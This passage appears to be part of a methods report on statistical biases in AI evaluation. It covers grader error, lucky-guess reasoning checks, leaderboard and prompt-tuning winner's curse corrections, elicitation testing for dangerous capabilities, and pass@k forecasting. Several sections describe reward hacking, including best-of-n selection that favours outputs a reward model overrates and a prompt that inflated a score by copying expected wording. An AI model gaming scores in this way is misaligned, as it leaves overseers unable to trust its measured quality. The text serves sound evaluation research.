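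The human labels were also limited. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on which were unsafe (reliability score 0.88), but only one person labelled the rest.

MLCommons grades each system relative to a reference system, which cancels errors that affect both equally. If the error rates were also the same for plain and disguised requests, the observed difference between the two would be smaller than the true one. It would equal the true difference multiplied by s − f, the rate at which the grader flags unsafe answers minus the rate at which it flags safe ones. But Maple and colleagues acknowledge that errors may vary between systems and attacks. In the extreme case, a grader that wrongly flagged 11.08% of safe answers to plain requests and 18.65% of safe answers to disguised ones would produce the published increase even if every answer were safe.

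### Right answers from bad reasoning

A score can also be misleading when the answer key is perfectly accurate, because a model may guess the right answer. With four options per question, random guessing finds the right one within ten attempts 94% of the time. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer in 1,024 attempts, and a model that could rule out most of the numbers would need far fewer attempts for the same chance.

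Whether a lucky guess matters depends on what the test is for. An agent that breaks into a computer does the same harm to the victim whether or not its reasoning was sound. But if a tester uses exam questions to judge whether a model could guide someone through a new problem, a lucky guess is a false sign of ability.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter score called CoT-Pass@K. It uses the standard pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. Suppose four of 16 attempts reach the right answer, but only one does so by sound reasoning. Pass@8 is then 96%, while CoT-Pass@8 is 50%.

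Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to answer the argument of Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a set that included many physics problems.

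*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) uses a different method and supports the concern about guessing. It flags solutions whose chance of reaching the right answer jumps only late in the reasoning, and concludes that these lucky guesses can greatly inflate pass@k on the 2025 AIME.

But Wen and colleagues needed another language model to check the reasoning, and that grader can make mistakes too. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three such graders, including the one Wen and colleagues had used. They made small changes to the reasoning, the answer or both in 720 solutions with correct answers. The table shows how often each grader accepted the altered solutions.

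| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Grader used by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer put in throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the graders detected the changed number in the reasoning. Two of them usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. These two seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. Leniency toward a single altered number would not explain why they accepted the wrong answer more often when more of the solution was wrong.

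Taşaltı and colleagues also found that, with 64 attempts per problem, the reasoning check lowered older models' scores by an average of 19.7 percentage points and newer models' scores by only 4.1. The drop was smaller for newer models partly because the graders approved more of their solutions. In addition, a problem counts as solved if the grader approves any one of its correct answers, and newer models often produce dozens. False approvals therefore accumulate across attempts, as other false successes do. If a grader approves 5% of flawed solutions, it has a 64% chance of approving at least one of 20 lucky answers to a problem.

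Even the remaining difference may have little to do with reasoning. When one grader assessed solutions that newer models wrote in their longer "thinking" mode, the check lowered the score by 5.7 points. Up to 93% of that drop came from cases where the grader ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

These results weaken the case made by Wen and colleagues but don't refute it. They studied an older base model, for which the check does make a large difference. They also read many solutions themselves and found correct answers that followed from flawed reasoning. But a grader that misses planted errors can't measure how much of the trained model's lead comes from better reasoning.

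### Selection by an imperfect scorer

Developers often choose the best of n outputs using a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. The chosen output's score rises with n, but its true quality may not. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that choosing outputs with an imperfect reward model can eventually lead to outputs that a stronger reward model scores lower. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that their work also showed that the gap between the score and true quality grows predictably as selection becomes stronger.

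An example shows how quality can first rise and then fall as n grows. Suppose we rank all the outputs a model might produce by reward score, from 0 to 100, and each output's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 1% are worthless outputs that the reward model overrates. The highest rank among n random outputs averages 100 × n/(n + 1), while the chosen output's average quality is 100 × n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n + 1).

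| Number of outputs n | Average rank of the chosen output | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | 75 | 72 |
| 10 | 91 | 81 |
| 30 | 97 | 71 |
| 100 | 99 | 36 |

If the reward model scores 1% of outputs far too high, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 outputs is scored this way and then selected. This follows from the formula for false successes, with f equal to 1%. The chance rises with the number of outputs, even though the reward model is a useful guide to the other 99%.

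Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat this as a form of the winner's curse. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also propose a method for finding the n at which quality peaks, but it requires some outputs whose true quality is known.

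The theorem allows steady improvement as well as eventual decline, though some accounts describe the decline as inevitable. In the simplest case, given in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a scorer rates every output too high by the same amount. Its ranking is still perfect, so taking the best of more outputs does no harm. The damage depends on which outputs the errors favour. The paper also describes a prompt change that raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

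The scorer used to select an output should not also produce the reported result. Because of the winner's curse, its score for the chosen output is too high on average, and we can't tell from that score alone how much of the winner's lead is real. Rerunning the scorer may remove some random noise, but an output that it mistakenly scored highly once will probably get a high score again.

A separate grader can catch many of these errors. Suppose a model fails all 100 of its attempts, and the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of failures. The scorer will wrongly accept at least one attempt 63% of the time, and this is the false success rate if its verdict is also the reported result. If the tester instead passes one accepted attempt to a second grader with the same error rate but independent errors, the rate falls to 0.63%. Graders with similar training may share many mistakes, as in the comparison by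 Chouldechova and colleagues, so the real improvement could be much smaller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends final checks that include human judgements the developer has not used for training or selection.

Nguyen and colleagues also advise using a separate final grader, although they did not always do so in their own experiment. The language model that graded the responses also wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based method, which had a success rate of 52.7% when graded by this model but 6.7% when graded by the classifier. The same model also guided another method by scoring its attempts, but there the classifier gave the higher success rate. Using the same model in both roles therefore does not always inflate the result, but readers cannot tell whether it has.

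An exact check is an exception. If passing a hacking test requires a secret code that the agent can get only from the target computer, the same check can select the successful attempt and report it.

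## Audits of leaderboards and tuned prompts

A winning score can be too high even when the grader makes no mistakes. Leaderboards and automatic prompt tuners both pick the highest of many noisy scores, so the published score includes the luck that helped the winner. Statisticians have four main ways to correct this bias, and several teams tried them on AI benchmarks in 2026.

### Four ways to correct a winning score

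The simplest correction is to rescore the winner on fresh tasks. The tester picks the setup with the highest score on one set of tasks, freezes it, runs it on a second set and reports only the second score. That score is unbiased if both sets contain the same kind of task and nobody uses the second set to choose the setup. The tester doesn't need to know how many setups were compared or how much they differ.

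Setting questions aside for rescoring leaves fewer for choosing the prompt. Suppose 20 prompts have true scores that average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the tester has 100 questions. Choosing on all 100 yields a prompt with a true score of 52.9% on average. Choosing on 50 and rescoring on the other 50 lowers that average to 52.2%, and the reported score has a standard error of 7 points. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results makes the score more precise, but the tester may choose a different prompt on each half, so the average measures the selection method rather than any one prompt.

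Testers can shrink every score towards the group average without running new tasks. This keeps only the share of each lead that is likely to be real, but testers have to estimate that share from the same scores, which requires assuming a shape for the distribution of true ability. A leaderboard with many weak models has a wide spread of scores, so shrinkage may barely change the leaders' scores even if their true abilities are nearly equal.

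As *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) work with the distribution of the winner's score given that it came first. Suppose one prompt scores 60% and the runner-up 58%, each with independent normal noise of 5 points. The winner would not have won with less than 58%, so its score comes from a normal curve cut off below 58%. The estimate is the true score for which half of the remaining curve lies above 60%, which is 52.7%. If the runner-up had scored 50%, the estimate would be 59.8%, because a winner that far ahead needed little luck to come first.

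This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but it becomes erratic when the leaders' scores are close. In the example, the 95% interval for the winner runs from 13% to 69%, and the estimate would fall to 26% if the runner-up had scored 59.5%. When a true score is far below the cut-off, any observed score that clears it will usually be just above it, so a winning score in that range can't rule out very low values. *Valuing Winners* notes that the intervals can be infinitely long.

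Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method, described in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). The tester first computes intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, then computes the winner's final interval, conditioning on which candidate won and on its true score lying inside its wide interval. With 20 independent prompts and 99.5% confidence in the first step, the wide intervals extend 18 points either side, so the winner's final interval can't go below 42%. But according to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the tester gives up the guarantee for each particular winner and keeps only the guarantee averaged over all possible winners.

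*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows when conditioning helps. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one if the candidate were no better than the baseline. Under the conditional method, the winner beats the baseline at the 5% level if its p-value is below 5% of the runner-up's. If the runner-up's is 0.5, the winner needs a p-value below 0.025, ten times the 0.0025 threshold under the usual correction for 20 candidates. If the runner-up's is 0.03, the winner needs one below 0.0015, which is stricter than the usual correction. Conditioning therefore suits cases where one candidate is strong and the rest are weak. It also requires a fixed rule for choosing the winner, so it doesn't apply when a tester keeps rewriting the leading prompt.

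Resampling the existing results can estimate the inflation in the winner's score. The tester draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, ranks all the models on those tasks, and measures how far the new winner's score on them exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The tester repeats this thousands of times, and the average excess estimates the inflation. Using every model's result on each drawn task preserves the luck that the models share.

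The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, underestimates the inflation when the leading models are equally good. Chance still separates their scores, and the bootstrap treats those gaps as real differences in ability. The model that was lucky on the real benchmark then wins many of the resamples without being lucky again. For equally good models with normal noise, the bootstrap estimate is on average only 1/√2, or 71%, of the true inflation. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the chance gaps and the resampling noise shrink at the same rate.

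Xu and colleagues, whose rule for test size came up earlier, use an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws only m of the N tasks. Smaller draws are noisier, so the accidental gaps matter less. The estimate then has to come back down to the noise level of the full benchmark:

√(m/N) × average excess of the winner's score in the draws

Among tied models, this correction removes on average 1/√(1 + m/N) of the inflation. With m = 268 draws from N = 500 tasks, their choice for SWE-bench Verified, that is 81%. A smaller m would remove more, but would also hide real differences between models. In their example of two models that are truly 10 points apart on 500 tasks, the winner's score is inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracts 0.18 points with 268 draws and 0.82 with 41.

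The same team compared several corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true ability of each of the 173 models was known. The comparison did not include conditional inference.

| Correction | Average error in the winner's score (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
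| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting and rescoring | +0.06 | 1.64 |

For the last row, they split the tasks in half 200 times, measured how far the winner's score dropped from one half to the other, and subtracted the average drop after scaling it to the full benchmark. This removed nearly all of the bias, but the size of the correction varied more between leaderboards than it did with the m-out-of-N bootstrap. Shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias, probably because a single smooth curve for all 173 models fits the crowded top of the table poorly. The methods differ much less in the right-hand column, because a correction can remove the average inflation but not the noise in an individual score.

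### How far leaderboard scores fall

Xu and colleagues then applied the m-out-of-N bootstrap to 14 public benchmarks from five families. The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The table shows selected results. Xu and colleagues put neighbouring models in the same tier if the ranks they usually get in the replays overlap.

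| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | After correction | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline service | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 of 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| AlpacaEval 2, judged answers | 805 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 of 208 |
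| WildBench, judged answers | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |

The corrections are largest on the smallest benchmarks. Scores on both 50-task benchmarks fall by more than three points, about as much as the improvement many developers claim for a new method.

In the February 2026 data from SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. Both ran Claude 4.5 Opus, but in different scaffolds. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the replays, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%, so the benchmark barely separated the three.

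The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven records were not necessarily pure luck, because the previous record was also a winning score and so was probably inflated too, and systems tested on the same tasks share part of their luck. Judging a single record would require comparing the new system with the old one task by task. Without that comparison, a half-point increase gives little reason to think that the new system is better.

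The top tier has 13 models when each model's range covers 80% of its ranks in the replays. It grows to 24 models at 95% and 29 at 99%. The tier shrinks to four if the replays let tasks from the same software project vary together, which may be more realistic because the 500 tasks come from only 12 projects. The estimated inflation changes much less. Before averaging over the two tied leaders, it is 1.12 points if tasks are independent and 1.16 if they vary together by project.

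To check the correction on real data, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 after correction. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 1.96 to 0.18. These errors are larger than the inflation on the full benchmarks because each ranking used only half the tasks.

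The correction failed in some individual cases that are not visible in the averages. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, where each half had 25 tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed only 4.6. On the airline test, it subtracted 1.6 points too many. The third-place model's uncorrected score on LiveBench's language test was already 1.6 points too low, and the correction lowered it by another 1.4. The method is therefore better for estimating the size of the problem across a leaderboard than for estimating one system's true score, especially on a small test.

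The correction also accounts only for selection among the submitted results. If a team submits the best of ten private runs, it has already selected once, and resampling the published results can't detect that.

More tasks would reduce the inflation. For SWE-bench Verified, about 630 tasks would limit it to one point, about 2,500 to half a point and about 63,000 to a tenth of a point. With 20 equally good prompts and independent errors, limiting it to one point would take far more tasks, 8,700. The leaderboard needs fewer because its systems often solve and fail the same tasks, which cancels much of the noise in their differences, and because only a few are close enough to compete for first place.

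### What a tuned prompt delivers on new questions

Prompt tuners write candidate prompts, test them on example questions, and use the results to write new ones, rather than just choosing from a fixed list. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the useful quantity is the average score on new questions when someone runs the tuner with a given budget and uses whatever prompt it returns. This score measures the tuning procedure rather than the winning prompt, which is only one of the procedure's possible outputs.

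The SIREN method starts after the tuner has finished and left a shortlist of prompts. The tester takes questions that the tuner has not used and splits them at random into two halves. Scores on one half determine how much weight each prompt gets, and the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half is the result for that split. The tester averages the results of ten splits. To get a confidence interval, the tester repeatedly gives the questions random weights and measures how much the result varies. This accounts for the fact that a question may affect the prompts' weights in one split and their final score in another.

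Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They used 11 open models, four token budgets and two tuners (random search and DSPy, a widely used program). They scored shortlists of ten prompts for random search and six for DSPy on 1,251 mathematics and 1,101 law questions. The table compares SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the highest score on the shortlist. A verdict is a judgement on whether the tuned system beats the default prompt.

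| Subject and tuner | Highest score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Correct verdicts from the highest score | Correct verdicts from SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

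Choosing the highest score appears to add one to three points of luck, and often to give the wrong verdict, when compared with the score that SIREN's own weighting rule would get. That rule barely favours the best prompt. It makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the prompt's score, with scores between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores 40% therefore gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, and the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt on a shortlist should beat the average one even without luck, so some of the one to three points should be a real difference between prompts.

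Zhang and colleagues examine this in an appendix by judging each method against its own target. On average, the highest score is too high by only 0.22 points and SIREN's absolute error is 0.24 points, and both methods give the correct verdict in 165 of 176 cases. This check may understate the effect of luck because it treats the questions already used as the whole population. With about 1,100 questions and scores near 30%, luck could raise the highest score by as much as about two points if ten prompts were equally good and their errors were independent. The experiment clearly shows that the reporting rule can change the verdict, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap is due to luck.

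A simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions gives cleaner evidence, because any lead must be luck. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, and was too high whenever it missed. Intervals built around SIREN's estimate contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

SIREN's guarantees hold only for a frozen shortlist. Running the tuner again could produce a different shortlist, and the interval doesn't include that variation. To see how much this matters, the researchers ran a simple tuner ten times on law questions with one model. The weighted shortlist from one run, chosen in advance, scored 0.5 points lower than the average across the prompts from all ten runs. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.0 points lower to 1.9 points higher, which is too wide to show that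 the two scores agree to within a point.

The mathematics also requires a smooth rule for choosing prompts, under which a small change in scores causes only a small change in weights. Picking the single best prompt breaks this condition, since the result on one question can change which prompt is picked. In simulations with two nearly equal prompts, intervals for a strict pick contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights. This limits SIREN's use for elicitation, because someone who wants to misuse a model will use their best prompt rather than a weighted draw from a shortlist. With the weights used in these experiments, SIREN would therefore tend to understate what that person can do.

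### Why a hundred prompts are not a hundred independent tries

A tester could also try to correct a winning score by subtracting the luck expected from the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (preprint, August 2026) shows that this correction can be far too large. It uses two small open models and three text-classification tasks (the sentiment of film reviews, whether a sentence is subjective, and the topic of news stories). The researchers recorded whether each of 105 to 111 prompts led to the right answer on each question. This let them repeat the selection of a prompt many times, with one to 100 candidates and 20 to 200 questions, and compare the winner's score with its accuracy on other questions.

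The inflation grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. With 100 prompts and 100 questions, it reached 8.8 points on the subjectivity task. That is below the 12.5 points that 100 equally good prompts with independent errors could have produced, and below the √(2 ln n) ceiling of 15.2. Correcting for the full number of prompts overshot by so much that it was worse than making no correction.

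The main reason is that the prompts tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Two estimates put the whole pool as equivalent to only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. A correction based on this effective number had the lowest or joint-lowest mean squared error of six ways to report the winner, including rescoring and a bootstrap.

The effective number is a rough summary. On 100 questions, the standard deviation of one score is at most 5 points, so an inflation of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard deviations. Under the standard formula, this would take about 16 independent draws, not two or three. Equal correlation between the prompts fits the result better. If all 100 prompts were equally good, a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors would reduce the expected inflation from 12.5 points to 8.8. A tester who has every prompt's result on every question can resample the questions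 directly instead of choosing between these summaries.

Prompts written by a language model added the least variety. Each contributed 0.02 to 0.04 of an independent draw, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for each handwritten prompt or paraphrase. Having a model write hundreds of prompts may therefore add less luck than hundreds of independent draws would, but the search is probably also narrower.

When the researchers ran a real search with EvoPrompt, a tuner that evolves new prompts from old ones, the inflation on all three tasks also fell within the range predicted by replaying the recorded results. So a team may be able to estimate how much luck affected its search result from one table of results, without repeating the search.

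### Selection among elicitation setups

When a team tries many prompts, tools and agent designs on a test of dangerous capabilities and reports only the best result, selection inflates the score, as it does on a leaderboard. The inflation is worse on small tests, and these tests are often small. Suppose a test has 30 tasks and the model's true success rate is 10% with each of 20 setups. If the errors are independent, the best setup will score 21% on average. If the developer has promised to act at a score of 20%, a single setup would reach that threshold 7% of the time, but at least one of the 20 would reach it 78% of the time.

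The chance errors of real setups are partly correlated, so the true figures would be lower. To measure how much lower, the team needs the results of every setup on every task, including abandoned setups. Even then, 30 tasks are few for a bootstrap, as LiveBench's instruction-following test showed. If the team wrote later setups after studying the failures of earlier ones on the same tasks, fresh tasks account for the extra fitting, but neither the bootstrap nor an effective number of candidates does.

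A team with a fixed budget also has to choose between testing more setups and using more tasks. The table shows four ways to spend 2,000 attempts, assuming the average setup scores 50% and the errors are normal and independent. A lead is the number of points by which the winner beats the average setup. The spread is the standard deviation of the setups' true scores.

| Setups and tasks | Reported lead, spread of 3 points | Real lead, spread of 3 points | Real lead, spread of 10 points |
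|---|---|---|---|
| 10 setups, 200 tasks | 7.1 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| 20 setups, 100 tasks | 10.9 | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| 50 setups, 40 tasks | 19.0 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| 100 setups, 20 tasks | 29.0 | 1.9 | 16.7 |

When the setups differ little, the widest search selects a worse setup than narrower searches do but reports a higher score. It reports 79% for a setup whose true score is about 52%. When the setups differ a lot, as they may if some include a tool that the model needs, a wider search is worth the loss of precision. The preprint on prompt pools found a similar pattern. Where accuracy was already near its ceiling, it was best to use nearly all of the budget on questions, but where there was room to improve, trying more prompts continued to help.

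Safety testers have good reason to want the score for the best setup available, since a thief who steals a model will use it. A score for the average setup, or one shrunk towards it, could hide a real danger. But the highest observed score can overstate the best setup's true score. In the earlier example with 20 unequal prompts, the tester reports 59.3%, but the best prompt has a true score of only 55.6%.

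Fresh runs of the winning prompt would average 53.4%. That is 2.2 points below the best prompt's true success rate, but it is the rate someone using the chosen prompt could expect. Apart from ordinary sampling error, it is also a lower bound on the best prompt's rate, since the best of the 20 prompts must be at least as good as the chosen one. To raise this bound, the tester has to search better. Testing all 20 prompts on twice as many tasks would raise the chosen prompt's true score to 54.1% on average. Retesting only the leaders should bring much of that gain with fewer runs, but if the tester uses the second round to choose again, the final score has to come from a third.

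Sometimes the attacker can try every setup on every task and will know when one has worked. The right measure is then the share of tasks that at least one setup solves, which needs no correction for the winner's curse if the grader is sound. Fresh runs are still useful because they show how often the attack can be repeated. Suppose 20 setups each get one run at breaking into a network and one succeeds, so the model can evidently do it. If the team then runs that setup 20 more times and every run fails, the 95% interval for its success rate is 0 to 17%. If 15 of the new runs succeed, the interval is 51% to 91%, and an attacker would need far fewer runs. The estimate should exclude the original success, because it is the reason the team chose that setup.

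Whether the team also needs new tasks depends on what the test is meant to represent. If the developer's promise covers only those 30 tasks, new runs on them are enough, even for a setup tuned to them. If the tasks represent a wider class of attacks, the team has to test the winning setup on tasks that were not used to select it.

A tester who keeps the inflated score as a safety margin doesn't choose the size of that margin, which depends on the number of tasks. In the example with 20 setups and a true success rate of 10%, the margin is 11 points on a test with 30 tasks and about 3 points on one with 300, so a team that improves its test by adding tasks unintentionally shrinks its margin.

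## Predicting rare successes from small samples

Fresh runs give a fair estimate of a success rate only if the rate is high enough for successes to turn up. When all of 1,000 attempts at a task fail, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 0.37%. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts could then have anything from no chance of success to near certainty. The uncertainty is greater for developers, because a popular model answers billions of requests, far more than any test can cover. Forecasting from a small test to so many requests requires an assumption about how the rare cases relate to the ones the tester has seen.

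### Why the last tasks take so long

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. When p is 5%, this chance falls from 36% after 20 attempts to less than 0.01% after 200. The share of a whole test set that remains unsolved often falls far more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this slower decline to the hardest tasks. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the rate of decline depends on how many tasks have p close to zero.

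Suppose that near zero the density of p across tasks is about C × p^(a−1), where C and a are positive constants. A smaller a means that more of the tasks with low p crowd right up against zero. The unsolved share after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k × C × p^(a−1) over p. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so only values of p up to a few times 1/k matter. Substituting u = kp moves k outside the integral:

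C × k^(−a) × ∫ u^(a−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(a) × k^(−a)

The integral from zero to infinity equals the gamma function Γ(a), which doesn't depend on k. The unsolved share therefore follows a power law, and each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by 10^a. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). With a = 0.1, as in the two-peaked beta distribution described earlier, ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by only about a fifth, from 69% after 20 attempts to 55% after 200 and 44% after 2,000.

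Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the density of p has this shape near zero. They checked the account on the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and on attacks against several well-known models with 159 harmful requests. Failures fell exponentially on each separate problem or request, while the averages followed power laws except for Llama 3 8B, where the failure share fell faster than any power law. Attacks on that model had succeeded on every request within the attempt budget, so there was no concentration of requests with success rates near zero to slow the decline.

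A pass@k curve that climbs steadily as k grows by several orders of magnitude mostly reflects the mix of tasks in the test set. The same model's curve would have a different slope on a test set with a different proportion of very hard tasks.

### Forecasting pass@k from a limited budget

The standard estimator of pass@k needs at least k attempts per task. To estimate pass@k for larger k, researchers have usually fitted a straight line to their estimates on logarithmic scales and extended it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on such a plot are not independent, because they all come from the same successes, and are not equally precise. The slope may also change beyond the data. Suppose the unsolved share of tasks after k attempts is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.1. Extending a line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts gives an unsolved share of 0.2% after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure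 is 2.6%.

Schaeffer and colleagues had instead sorted the observed success rates into bins and fitted a beta distribution to the bins. Kazdan and colleagues found that this puts too many tasks near zero and so makes pass@k too low at large k. Their own method also assumes that p follows a beta distribution across tasks, with parameters α and β, but it works from the raw counts. The probability of s successes in b attempts is then

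C(b, s) × Be(s + α, b − s + β) / Be(α, β)

where Be is the beta function. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and predict

pass@k = 1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β)

For large k, the unsolved share in this formula falls like k^(−α), as in the derivation above. The method gives even a task that has never been solved a nonzero chance of success. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a task that failed all 20 attempts gets an average p of about 0.5%.

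Kazdan and colleagues also allocate attempts adaptively, giving each new one to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. An easy task's pass@1,000 is practically the same whether its p is 25% or 75%, so further attempts at it would not help the estimate.

The forecasts were tested on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each forecasting method used small samples of these attempts to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. The proposed method's predictions came closest to the results from the full records across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Straight-line fits did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%.

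One simulation forecast results for k = 1,000 using 64 tasks, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an average of four attempts per task. The typical error was 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 points for the new one. When both methods directed their attempts at the hard tasks, the errors were 5 points and 0.2 points. This setup favors the new method because an even spread is itself a beta distribution. Real difficulties may not follow one, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast could then settle on the wrong value even with unlimited data.

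### What the counts leave open

With one attempt per task, a 50% score could mean that the model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Adding more tasks with one attempt each would not distinguish these cases, but a second attempt per task would, since pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, in general, the overall counts from n attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n, but usually leave a range of possible values for larger k, however many tasks the tester adds.

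The range can be wide. For example, p might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one test set, while in a second set half the tasks have a p of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. With three attempts per task, both sets produce the same proportions of tasks with zero, one, two and three successes. After 100 attempts, 1% of tasks remain unsolved in the first set and fewer than one in a billion in the second.

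Singh and Singh applied this to four sets of results from the public records of Brown and colleagues' experiment. They examined how precisely 16 attempts per task, without sampling noise, would determine the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts. Across the four sets, the highest share consistent with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per task, the range on the mathematics problems shrank to about 3% of the value. Adding attempts per task can therefore improve this kind of forecast more than adding tasks, whereas the earlier advice for measuring pass@1 precisely favored adding tasks.

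They also checked the beta-binomial forecast, which put the unsolved share 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range in three of the four cases and was at least 85 times too low in the fourth. The fourth case was a set of school mathematics problems in which one problem with a p of 0.13% accounted for nearly all the remaining failures, and every other problem had a p above 20%. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems can't account for a single hard one. The error made little difference to pass@1,000, which was close to 100% either way because the true unsolved share was only about 0.2%.

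Testers who distrust all such curves can use a simple bound instead. If a share q of tasks would remain unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number k is between q^(k/n) and q. The lower end applies if all tasks are equally hard, and the upper end if the unsolved ones are impossible. For example, if half the tasks would remain unsolved after 16 attempts, between 0.1% and 50% would remain unsolved after 160. Because q is itself an estimate, the actual range is wider.

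Information other than counts can narrow the range. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to predict a model's success rate on a question from the model's internal activity. On 500 mathematics problems, its pass@64 predictions for individual questions were typically off by 5 to 12 points for three models, without repeated sampling of the new questions. Guessing from whether one response was correct gave errors of 21 to 39 points. They didn't test successes that take thousands of attempts, where the classifier would have few examples to learn from.

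### The three limit laws

Forecasting the most dangerous of a million queries differs from forecasting a million attempts at one task, and it calls for extreme value theory. The expected maximum of normal scores, used earlier, applies when the tester knows the whole distribution, whereas extreme value theory needs only the upper tail. Its central theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. If the distribution of that maximum, shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, the shape must be one of three, much as averages settle into a bell curve.

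| Limit law | Chance that the rescaled maximum is below x | Upper tail of the original scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | Usually unlimited, and thinner than any power of the score | Normal, exponential, lognormal |
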